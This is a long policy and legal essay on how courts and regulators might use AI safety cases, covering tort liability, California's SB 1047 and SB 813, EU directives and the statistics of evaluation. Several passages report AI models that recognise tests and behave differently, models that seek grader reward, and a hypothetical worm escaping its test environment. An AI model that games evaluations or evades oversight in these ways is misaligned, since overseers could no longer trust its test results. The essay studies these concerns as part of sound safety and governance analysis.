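A developer's safety case might discuss attacks on hospitals, compare three monitors, report an outside test of the chosen one, and explain why the remaining risk seemed acceptable. This would be good evidence of care even if such an attack later succeeded, because negligence law does not require a company to prevent every harm. It would also help jurors judge the decision by what the developer knew at the time, which is difficult once they know the outcome.

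Suppose the safety case also contains the sentence "The monitor works only in English, and we will add other languages after launch." If the criminal wrote in Portuguese, the hospital's lawyers could use that sentence to show that the developer knew about the gap, had a way to close it, and launched anyway. They might also ask for punitive damages, an extra sum that courts can award for especially reckless behaviour.

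A developer that admits a gap in its safety case may still have taken reasonable care, since it may have had a good reason to accept the gap. For example, if its monitor could not yet handle some languages, it may have blocked them in the meantime, and a criminal may have found a way round the block. But the developer has to give its reason in the safety case. A developer that records a serious doubt and then releases the model without responding to it is probably in a worse position than one that never wrote the doubt down.

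Safety cases also fit negligence law imperfectly because they argue that a risk is acceptable, whereas a court judges the developer's conduct. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) argues for focusing on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems rather than on the characteristics of the systems. On this approach, a court would give less weight to the conclusion that a model was safe than to records of who tested it, what they found and how managers responded. A safety case with a false conclusion could still help the developer if competent people had good reasons to believe it.

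*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that risks also emerge during development, so the relevant conduct may occur before release. In one hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In a lawsuit over such an accident, or over the attack on Hugging Face, a safety case for training or testing would matter more than one for release.

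According to DLA Piper (2025), California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". They can still use other defences, such as that they took reasonable care.

### Disclosure and the incentive to write less

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. English courts have a similar process, called disclosure. A developer would probably have to hand over a safety case that its managers had used to decide on a release, and perhaps the drafts and reviewers' comments. Legal privilege protects confidential legal advice, so a company might ask its lawyers to run the review. But privilege generally does not cover the underlying facts, such as test results, and a safety case that the lawyers kept to themselves would be less useful to engineers.

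Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies may try to minimise their liability instead of the risk. A company may avoid investigating or documenting a danger in case the record later helps someone prove negligence. For example, the hospital's lawyers could not have quoted the sentence about English if an engineer had only mentioned the problem to a manager in conversation.

A missing test weakens a developer's safety case, but in court it may leave the claimant without evidence, because the claimant has to prove that the developer was careless. Failing to test can itself be negligent, although the claimant may still have to show what the test would have found. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence, but this does not help the claimant if nobody kept records in the first place.

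Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, puts the objection more strongly. Because society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own models, he considers tort liability inadequate and in some respects "actively perverse". He still gives a qualified defence of negligence law as the main basis for tort claims over foundation models, but he thinks governments urgently need institutions that can investigate and reduce the risks before harm occurs.

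Van der Merwe and colleagues (2024) suggest three ways for legislatures to reduce companies' incentive to stay ignorant of their risks. Legislatures could require companies to investigate and document those risks, though a company could still comply with a bland document. They could make a proper investigation count as evidence of care, so that an honest safety case brings some legal benefit. For certain risks, they could also replace negligence with strict liability, under which a defendant must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A company would then have little reason to hide evidence of carelessness, because carelessness would no longer decide the case, but it might still want to hide evidence that its model caused the harm.

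### The tort proposals of 2024

Van der Merwe and colleagues want tort law to fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI properly, and to support regulation afterwards. They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They never use the term "safety case", but they suggest that statutes could require developers to evaluate their models and to deliberate adequately about the risks before major decisions. A developer could naturally use a safety case to show that it had done both.

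They give several reasons why lawsuits alone are not enough. A person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. Claims can take years or decades to reach judgment, and most viable ones settle before then, so courts might take a long time to establish what a good safety case looks like. Judges and juries may also lack the expertise to evaluate one. They can hear expert witnesses, but many leading researchers have close ties to AI companies.

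Liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A company worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a twentieth of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it at most a twentieth of the financial incentive it needs to take proper care.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central policy problem of frontier AI. He disagrees that tort law should mainly fill gaps. But he wants to change the law considerably. In a summary of his work, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he objects that claimants must currently prove negligence.

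Weil prefers strict liability. Courts already apply it to activities considered abnormally dangerous, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* Weil cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. The tiger's owner has to pay if it injures a neighbour, however good the fence was. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but note that courts are reluctant to add activities to the list.

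Under strict liability, the developer in the hospital example would have to pay even if it proved that it had been careful. A safety case would be much less useful as a defence, but the developer could still use it to decide which precautions would save money. It would buy the $3 million monitor if that avoided $7.5 million of expected damages, and no court would have to decide whether the monitor was a reasonable precaution.

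A safety case could still affect how much the developer pays in damages. Weil wants punitive damages to reflect the risk of catastrophes too large to insure against or pay for. Suppose a deployment carries a 1% chance of a $20 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million, but the developer can ignore most of this because it could never pay $1 trillion. If courts add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer also expects to pay $10 million in punitive damages, and has to take that into account before deploying. To calculate the award, the court needs an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The safety case may contain one, which gives the developer a reason to make the estimate low.

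In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, one reply concedes that companies might work hard to eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the risk of catastrophe. It proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on whether preventing a particular kind of accident also reduces the larger risk. This is a good answer in principle, but a court would have to judge a technical relationship that AI researchers dispute.

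Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also discusses compulsory liability insurance for training and deploying advanced systems. An insurer could ask to read a safety case before setting the premium, so the document would be useful before anyone was hurt. Van der Merwe and colleagues are also interested in insurance, but warn that insurers may be unable to price such uncertain and potentially enormous risks.

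Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) wrote a primer for the research organisation RAND on what existing American tort law means for developers whose models cause large-scale harm or help people cause it. The primer implies a use for safety cases, since developers facing negligence claims will want evidence of care.

### SB 1047 and the reasonable care standard

California's SB 1047 would have specified how courts should use a developer's safety documents. Its first version relied on a certified judgement about safety before training. By July 2024, the bill required testing that gave "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and it would have let the state seek large penalties even if no harm had occurred.

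Anthropic (2024) wrote to a committee chair that month that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. The company objected to "pre-harm enforcement" because the best safety practices were still a subject of original research. Its leaders had spent months writing its own policy, and they found many ambiguities in it when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic thought there was a substantial risk that the state would be wrong about which practices work.

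The proposal relied on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol but could decide what to put in it. The state could act before a catastrophe mainly if a developer had failed to publish or implement its protocol or had lied about it, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. If a defect in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

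Anthropic argued that developers owed a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it, because they can train a model to refuse. It contrasted them with a laptop manufacturer, which a court would rightly not blame for a terrorist attack planned on its laptop because it could not realistically have prevented it. Anthropic described the protocols as public records of what companies believed reasonable care required. A safety case could serve the same purpose for a single model.

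The letter also argued that honest sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". This is a weak point in the proposal, because the public shares the peril. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that, if liability is the only constraint, the companies most eager to release models will be those that judge their models safest, however irrationally. Anthropic's clause would also have applied only to mass casualties or damage above $500 million, which is roughly the level at which a company may be unable to pay in full.

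Legislators accepted part of the proposal. The text that the California Legislature passed in late August required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The protocol had to specify protections that would fulfil this duty if the developer carried them out, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had. To decide whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, a court would have considered:

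- the quality of the protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks

These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer could follow an excellent protocol and still be found liable, and a court could find the whole industry's protocols inadequate.

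The protocol was closer to a safety framework than a safety case, but a safety case would have been very good evidence on the last consideration. The bill also partly addressed the incentive to write less, by making it hard for developers to legally avoid recording their doubts. They would have had to keep detailed test records and submit a yearly statement assessing, among other things, the risk that following the protocol might not be enough.

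Only the attorney general could have sued under the bill's main provisions, but injured people would have kept their right to sue for negligence. Most financial penalties against developers would have required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an order before any harm occurred, and the bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

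On 21 August, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom in a second letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It welcomed the link between liability and the quality of the protocol, but remained concerned about court orders issued before any harm occurred and about a state agency's power to set binding requirements for auditors.

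Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his veto message, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), he questioned whether the law should cover models because of their cost and computing power or because of the actual risks they pose. That objection concerned the bill's scope rather than its way of judging reasonable care. California's later reporting law, *California SB 53* (2025), uses similar language without the same mechanism. Legislators declared in its findings that safety would partly depend on developers "taking due care".

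Anthropic has since moved away from relying on deterrence. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models and for the government to be able to block or reverse a release.

### Whether an audit protects a developer in California

California returned to the question of legal protection with SB 813, which changed a great deal before Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The original bill would have allowed private organisations, designated by the attorney general, to certify AI models and applications. In the hospital example, certification or an audit would have had a different effect under each version:

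| Version | Legal effect | Consequence for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence to everything except intentional misconduct | It loses even if it can prove carelessness |
| Amendment agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took due care | It must produce evidence to overcome the presumption |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | It must prove carelessness as usual, and the developer can point to the audit |

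The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis strongly criticised the first version. According to the analysis, a company might notice serious faults in certified self-driving software, put the cars on the road anyway and kill a pedestrian, and the family could not recover damages from the company. Once a product was certified, its developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. Because certifiers would compete for customers, they might also lower their standards. Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of claimants' lawyers, added that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards.

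The final law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes the fact that an auditor has performed an audit to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". An audited developer therefore gets neither a defence nor a presumption. SB 1047 used much the same wording. The law does not require anyone to have an audit, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a company liable. Nor does it restrict use of the audit to the defence, so a claimant could presumably use a critical audit against the developer.

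A state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating expert auditors. According to CIO Dive, Newsom signed a second bill at the same time, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The audits in SB 813 examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. They are narrower than a safety case, and the law gives safety cases no special status. A developer could still offer its safety case as ordinary evidence of care and use the audit to support it.

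Refusing automatic protection seems sensible while nobody knows how to certify a frontier model reliably. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a law protecting any company that follows certain standards could discourage companies from doing better, just as specific rules could. Under California's approach, however, a cautious developer cannot know in advance how much its audit will help, and may decide not to pay for one.

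### The EU's abandoned directive

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have addressed the disclosure problem differently. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could have presumed that a company had breached its duty of care if it refused. In some cases they could also have presumed that the company's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output, which would have helped claimants establish causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

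The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful, so a safety case cannot serve as a general defence. In most circumstances, however, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A safety case may help here, because a thorough record of what the developer looked for would be useful evidence.

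## Whether to require safety cases before the science of evaluation has matured

All these roles depend on someone being able to tell a good safety case from a bad one. In 2024 even people who promoted safety cases doubted that anyone could do this for the most dangerous models they foresaw. A government could delay any legal requirement until the methods improve, or impose one early so that developers and officials improve the methods by using them.

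### The case for waiting

AISI said in August 2024 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models, because anyone writing one would have to assume the results of future experiments or the availability of new methods. It called experience with weaker models "helpful but insufficient", because many details would differ. Researchers also disagreed strongly about whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures, and about whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves.

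Buhl and colleagues thought regulators might want to delay using safety cases until they could tell developers what they expected. Without such guidance, developers would not know whether the regulator would accept their test results. One developer might test its model as it stood, while another might first train its model to succeed at the dangerous tasks.

Most early safety cases would rest on capability evaluations, and Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) argues that these are not yet reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. It cites research in which small changes to a prompt's format shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Safety evaluations also have to find the most a model can do, and their results depend on how well testers prompt it. In late 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge with one prompting method and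 lost to it with another. Within days, Microsoft set a new record with a third method. An inability argument that relied on any one of these methods could have been out of date a week later.

Apollo Research compared AI evaluation to aviation, where pioneers first struggled to make aeroplanes fly reliably. Companies and governments began to agree on basic standards between about 1920 and 1950, and statistical analysis supported those standards from about 1960. Apollo considered a field "ready for law" only when experts widely agree on the tests and everyone knows what should follow from each result. It thought evaluations of dangerous capabilities were still very far from this. A company that loses a lot of money because its model failed a test may challenge the decision in court, and Apollo did not think the evaluations of 2024 could withstand that scrutiny.

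The main risk of requiring safety cases early is false assurance with official approval. Customers can discount a company's claim that its own product is safe. If a regulator has accepted the claim, a hospital may connect the model to its patient records without further checks, and the regulator may be slow to admit a mistake. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in confirming that a system is safe. Better tests alone would not remove this danger, since Leveson and Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases in industries with far more experience of using them.

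### Whether better tests of models would settle the question

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give a reason to doubt that the science of evaluation will ever mature as regulators might hope. They argue that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies how and where people will use the model. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email that links to a malicious web page. The model writes the email but has no access to the page, so it could not refuse all such requests without refusing to write emails. Someone making a biological weapon would likewise mostly ask questions about ordinary biology.

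Their argument mainly concerns misuse, and they accept some exceptions, such as content that is harmful however it is used. They still want red teams to find out what new things attackers can do with the best models, so that others can prepare defences such as email filters. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees with many of their points but objects to blanket statements, because some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

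This argument gives regulators little reason to wait, because if safety depends on the setting, there will never be a perfect test of models. A safety case at least covers the setting. But a developer cannot describe every setting in which people will use a general-purpose model, and it does not control defenses such as email filters. For a harm like phishing, it could probably argue only that its model adds little to what criminals can already do.

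### How many trials a low failure rate takes

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model gives dangerous instructions in fewer than 1 in 100,000 trials. It runs *n* trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The developer can rule out that rate with 95% confidence once the chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

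Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it takes 299,572 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. A model that fails at exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing 100,000 trials without a failure.

The table shows how the number grows as the rate falls. A single failure raises the number by more than half. The last column accounts for similarity between prompts.

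| Failure rate to rule out | Independent trials needed, no failures | Independent trials needed, one failure | Prompts needed, no failures, if they come in groups of 25 similar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 470,000 | about 1,000,000 |

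If each trial were an hour-long task for an AI agent, a thousand copies of the model could complete 300,000 trials in under two weeks. Writing 300,000 realistic and sufficiently different tasks would be much harder, as would judging the results. An expert who spent ten minutes on each result would need about 25 working years.

Safety benchmarks can, however, support claims about frequent failures. Kaur examined eight widely used test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. Seven were large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 if the model failed on none of the prompts, though none could rule out 1 in 1,000. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. For the rarest harms, developers need other kinds of evidence, because no benchmark of a feasible size would be enough.

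Wasil and colleagues gave the example of a 1 in 100,000 limit on the risk of a catastrophe. Even 300,000 trials without a failure would not show that a model meets this limit, because they only help establish the failure rate per request, which is one premise of the argument. If criminals send the model a million dangerous requests a year, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 lets about ten through. The developer would still have to explain why ten successful requests a year are very unlikely to cause a disaster. Testing the limit directly would take 300,000 entire deployments without a catastrophe.

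Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing. The observer should expect an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. By the same reasoning, an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer who started with strong confidence in the program would need less testing, but that confidence would need its own scientific basis.

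Littlewood and Strigini looked for such a basis in mathematical proofs, good development methods and experience with similar products. They concluded that combining these sources helps, but not nearly enough. For instance, someone with no prior opinion who sees a method succeed *n* times out of *n* should put the chance of another success at only (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe launches, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will go wrong.

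### Why tests of AI models do not meet the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and model tests usually are not. Test writers tend to write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard formula from survey statistics. If *n* prompts come in groups of *m*, with a correlation of *ρ* between results in the same group, they provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent prompts. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs about 3.4 times as many prompts as it would if they were independent. The formula is only an approximation, but ignoring the correlation always produces an error in the developer's favour.

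The model also has to stay the same throughout the trials. If it fails on trial 200,000 and the developer retrains it, the developer cannot simply resume counting. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that engineers can regain their earlier confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time. Frontier developers change their models often, so they would rarely have time to build a long record for any one version.

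Another assumption is that the trials represent real use. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This does not show that the benchmark prompts differ from attackers' requests, which matter more for catastrophic risks. Nobody seems to have published a large collection of real attacks for comparison.

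Attackers also do not choose their requests at random. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A random test of 300,000 prompts would probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day and post it online. The failure rate in random tests would then be a poor measure of how often people misuse the model.

Finally, the model must behave in the same way during tests as it does in use. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) compares this problem to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. On the road, Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American law allowed. Testing more cars in the laboratory would not have revealed this. A model that can detect when it is being tested could cause the same problem, even if nobody had programmed it to cheat.

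Skilled red teams can get around some of these limits because they look for weaknesses instead of sampling at random. In an illustration by Kaur, a red team's methods would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. A model would have to pass about 4,400 benchmark prompts in a row to lower the odds as much, if a dangerous model failed one prompt in a thousand and an acceptable model failed one in two thousand. But if the team's methods also worked against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third.

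A regulator therefore needs to know how often the red team would have succeeded against a dangerous model and how often against an acceptable one. Developers can estimate the first rate by using the team's methods on a model they already know to be dangerous. Kaur says that laboratories routinely make such models but almost never report the rate. The estimate would also be too high if the new model could recognise a test and the reference model could not. The second rate is harder still to estimate, because someone has to know that the comparison models are acceptable.

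### The case for starting early

Buhl and colleagues accept that the methods are immature but do not think developers should wait. They argue that people will probably have to write safety cases to get better at writing them. If a regulator waits for established standards, therefore, none may emerge. AISI similarly thought it was "crucial to start now" with sketches, and expected many of the lessons to carry over even if the details changed.

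Developers may also have little reason to improve the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a company gains nothing by building the best possible attack on its own model if it has no way to stop that attack, because it would have to admit to knowingly releasing a model that could do harm. They conclude that outsiders should lead red-teaming. Requiring safety cases could also help, because a developer that bears the burden of proof would benefit from a test strong enough to persuade a sceptical reviewer.

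Aviation's history supports requiring safety cases early more than it supports waiting. The US Air Commerce Act, which Apollo Research cites as an example of early standards, dates from 1926, more than 30 years before the period that Apollo considers mature. Even in that later period, regulators did not have a complete way to measure safety. According to Littlewood and Strigini, civil aircraft were supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, but this requirement excluded software faults. They thought it unreasonable to exempt only software from numerical requirements. Still, governments regulated aircraft for decades without being able to prove that aircraft software met such a limit.

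Buhl and colleagues distinguish an immature method from missing safeguards. If people do not yet agree on how to write or judge a safety case, decision-makers should be cautious about relying on one. But if a model can do great harm and nobody knows how to prevent it, the developer should not deploy the model. Better methods for writing and judging safety cases would not make that model safe, so a regulator has no reason to wait for them before refusing permission.

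The distinction can be hard to apply. A regulator that receives an unconvincing safety case may not know whether the model is unsafe or the methods for showing its safety are poor, and the developer can always blame the methods. Buhl and colleagues accept that people could in theory have good reasons to trust a system without being able to write those reasons down, but find it hard to imagine examples in practice. Their rule also applies only to models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and identifying those models would require the same evaluations whose reliability is in doubt.

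However, crude evaluations are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If a tester gets a model to break into a well-defended network, and others can repeat the result, the model can do it, even if the tester's methods were otherwise poor. If the tester fails, a better tester may still succeed. A regulator can therefore justify refusing some models before the science is mature enough to justify approving others. This is a bigger problem for a regulator that wants to license most models than for one that only wants to stop the most dangerous ones.

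### Advice before approval

Early reviews could be advisory, as GovAI proposed, so that officials can practice before anyone relies on their approval. The officials would still learn little about how often approved models cause catastrophes, because a few years without one is weak evidence about rare events.

Advisory reviews can still cause false assurance if a developer advertises that the government has read its safety case. Reviewers could reduce this risk by judging each claim separately instead of giving a single verdict on the whole document. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, classifies each claim as supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable, and specifies that unresolved does not mean safe. The evaluator must also choose the maximum acceptable failure rate before the test. If that rate were 1 in 1,000 and 500 trials produced no failures,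 the results would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 6 in 1,000, so the claim would remain unresolved.

In the early years, a reviewer would probably mark many of the most important claims as unresolved. Under an advisory scheme, the developer could release the model anyway, but customers would have a list of what the developer had failed to show. A licensing regulator could refuse permission or allow a limited release while the developer collected more evidence.

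Some improvements need no new science. A regulator could immediately require developers to report the exact numbers of harmful outputs and trials, which they already have. Kaur looked at nine published safety documents and found only one result that gave both numbers. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for example, says that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers could not work out how often a user would see one.

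### What has changed since 2024

Concern about models recognising tests has grown. Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In July 2026 Apollo reported that visible misbehaviour was declining in frontier models, but that developers' use of reinforcement learning made models more inclined to seek whatever they believed their grader would reward. A fall in bad behaviour during tests could therefore mean that models have become safer or just better at producing what the grader rewards. A developer making a trustworthiness argument has to show which is true.

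The best models are also too capable for some tests to measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 it said that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Inability arguments need an upper limit on what a model can do, but once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the results show only that it is at least that capable. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) notes that developers of static benchmarks already expect their benchmarks to become much less useful or obsolete within months. The science may therefore take much longer to mature than it did in aviation, where the product changed more slowly.

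Inability arguments have become less useful, especially in cybersecurity, where OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold. Buhl and colleagues had warned that the alternatives, such as control and trustworthiness arguments, were untested in the real world, and that the stakes would be higher by the time safety cases depended on them. This strengthens both positions. Developers now need the least mature arguments, so approval based on them could easily be wrong. But the period in which developers and officials could have practised on less dangerous models is ending, at least for cyber risks.

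The period since 2024 is also a limited test of waiting, since no government required a full safety case and developers were free to experiment. Developers and AISI produced templates, sketches, risk reports and guidelines, but apparently no complete safety case for AISI to review. Voluntary practice has therefore yielded less experience than GovAI hoped. No agreed method emerged in those two years, though nobody can say whether a legal requirement would have done better.

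Recent reviews suggest that immature tests are only part of the problem with AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues find that these safety cases also lack established engineering practices, which developers could adopt without waiting for a better science of evaluation. They credit AI researchers with rigorous evaluation methods, which they think could form an important part of a fuller safety case. A regulator that waits for the method to settle may also end up with a checklist. Feakins and colleagues object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal to turn safety cases into hard standards, because fixed standards lack the flexibility that justified safety cases in the first place.

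A safety case usually ends with a yes-or-no claim, such as that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and the decision-maker still has to ask how likely that claim is to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an existing assurance method to an inability argument about cyber misuse, so that people can express their confidence as a probability and see which doubts matter most.

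The possibility of a mistake in a safety case can easily add more risk than the developer calculated. Suppose a developer concludes that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake. If the yearly risk would be 1% given such a mistake, that possibility alone adds a risk of 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the developer's figure. More trials would reduce the total only if they made a mistake less likely. The regulator would do better to have people look for errors in the argument, which officials can learn to do only by reviewing real safety cases.

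## Which groups favoured which role, and how the roles combine

The groups that proposed roles for safety cases overlapped. David Krueger of the University of Cambridge worked with both Clymer's and Wasil's teams, and contributed to the *Science* version of the paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Akash Wasil led "Affirmative safety" after co-writing "Taking control". Markus Anderljung of GovAI contributed to papers on licensing, reporting, tort law and safety cases within about fifteen months.

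The same person can favour licensing for models that might escape human control and voluntary sharing for models already on sale. The table therefore shows what each work or organisation recommended in 2023 and 2024, which may differ from what individual contributors wanted.

| Proposer | Role favoured | Main reason given | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Research on sketches | Nobody could yet write full safety cases for much more advanced models | Firmly on starting research; left the regulatory role open |
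| Google DeepMind | Its own deployment decisions | Safeguards on dangerous models must hold up against attack | Company policy, which it could revise |
| Anthropic | Its own decisions, with liability after a catastrophe | The state could easily be wrong about which safety practices work | Changed by 2026, when its chief executive wanted compulsory testing; wrote of an "affirmative case" |
| Buhl and colleagues (GovAI) | Internal use and voluntary sharing, then reporting or compliance checks | Safety cases are flexible and use developers' expertise | Firmly on starting now, tentatively on regulation |
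| Clymer and colleagues | Approval before deployment | Existing demands for evidence of safety were too vague | Left open whether a regulator or an industry committee decides |
| Bengio and colleagues | Burden of proof on developers; readiness to license exceptionally capable systems | Tests can easily miss dangers | Firmly on the burden of proof; licensing only for some future systems |
| Wasil and colleagues | Approval before development and deployment | Other dangerous industries expect developers to show that risks are acceptable | Firmly on the principle; the risk limits were illustrations |
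| Miotti and Wasil | Approval before training, and a ban above a higher threshold | It is too late to act once tests find an extinction risk | Firmly; wrote of "affirmative evidence", not safety cases |
| van der Merwe and colleagues | Liability until regulation arrives, and alongside it afterwards | Tort law already applies to developers | Would "probably" choose regulation over tort law; never used the term "safety case" |
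| Weil | Liability as the main instrument | It addresses the central policy problem directly | Firmly |
| Ramakrishnan (2026) | Negligence law, with regulation in advance | Liability alone discourages developers from investigating risks | Firmly on the need for regulation |

The absence of the term "safety case" matters little for Miotti and Wasil, because their affirmative evidence would serve the same purpose. It matters more for the tort scholars, because a court can judge a company's conduct from emails and test records if there is no safety case.

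### Why they disagreed

Expectations about timing explain much of why the groups favoured different roles. In October 2023 Miotti and Wasil wrote that many experts thought extreme dangers could plausibly emerge within two to five years. If so, a regulator has little time to practise on easy cases. AISI allowed that models might stop improving before they could pose severe risks, and thought the uncertainty was a reason to prepare for both outcomes. Research on safety case sketches suits that position because it wastes little effort if the danger never comes. GovAI was unsure how risky frontier AI would become, so it made its support for regulation conditional.

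The groups also trusted developers in different ways. Buhl et al. and Bengio et al. wanted to draw on what developers know about their systems. They did not have to assume that developers would put safety first, because someone else would review the argument. Miotti and Wasil were more worried about developers' motives. They pointed out that the early scaling policies let a company set its policy aside if it thought a competitor was creating unacceptable risks, and that the company itself decided which competitors were irresponsible. They also cited a poll in which 82% of Americans did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The poll is weak evidence of how executives would behave, but Anthropic's later retreat from its pledge to pause fits their concern fairly well.

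Doubts about regulators led people to different conclusions. Bengio and colleagues thought governments might not quickly acquire the expertise to test models reliably, so they wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. Governments would still have to judge the developers' arguments, so they also wanted governments to employ experts and outside auditors and to run their own evaluations. Anthropic, which doubted in 2024 that a state agency would choose the right practices, preferred penalties after a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues saw an advantage in courts, which can judge each case on its facts and do not have to keep a set of rules up to date. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency.

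People also disagreed about who should bear the burden when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Suppose a model is probably harmless but its developer cannot show this. Under licensing, the developer loses sales and its customers have to wait. If the developer decides alone, the public bears the risk. If the model causes harm, negligence law leaves the losses with the victims unless they can prove carelessness, while strict liability moves them to the developer, up to what it can pay.

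Bengio and colleagues argue that safety cases are politically viable even among people who disagree about how advanced AI will become, because it is easier to show that a system is safe if it cannot do very much. If progress stalls, the requirement will be a small burden. This should reassure people who expect AI to remain weak much more than people who expect models to become very capable and stay harmless, since the developers of those models would face the full burden.

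People who agree about the danger can still prefer different roles. Weil takes catastrophic risk seriously and wants liability to be the main instrument. He reports in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt either the risk of catastrophe or the chance of getting the proposals enacted. Miotti and Wasil would presumably object instead that nobody can sue after an extinction. Weil intends punitive damages for smaller accidents to influence developers before then, but they depend on a smaller accident happening first.

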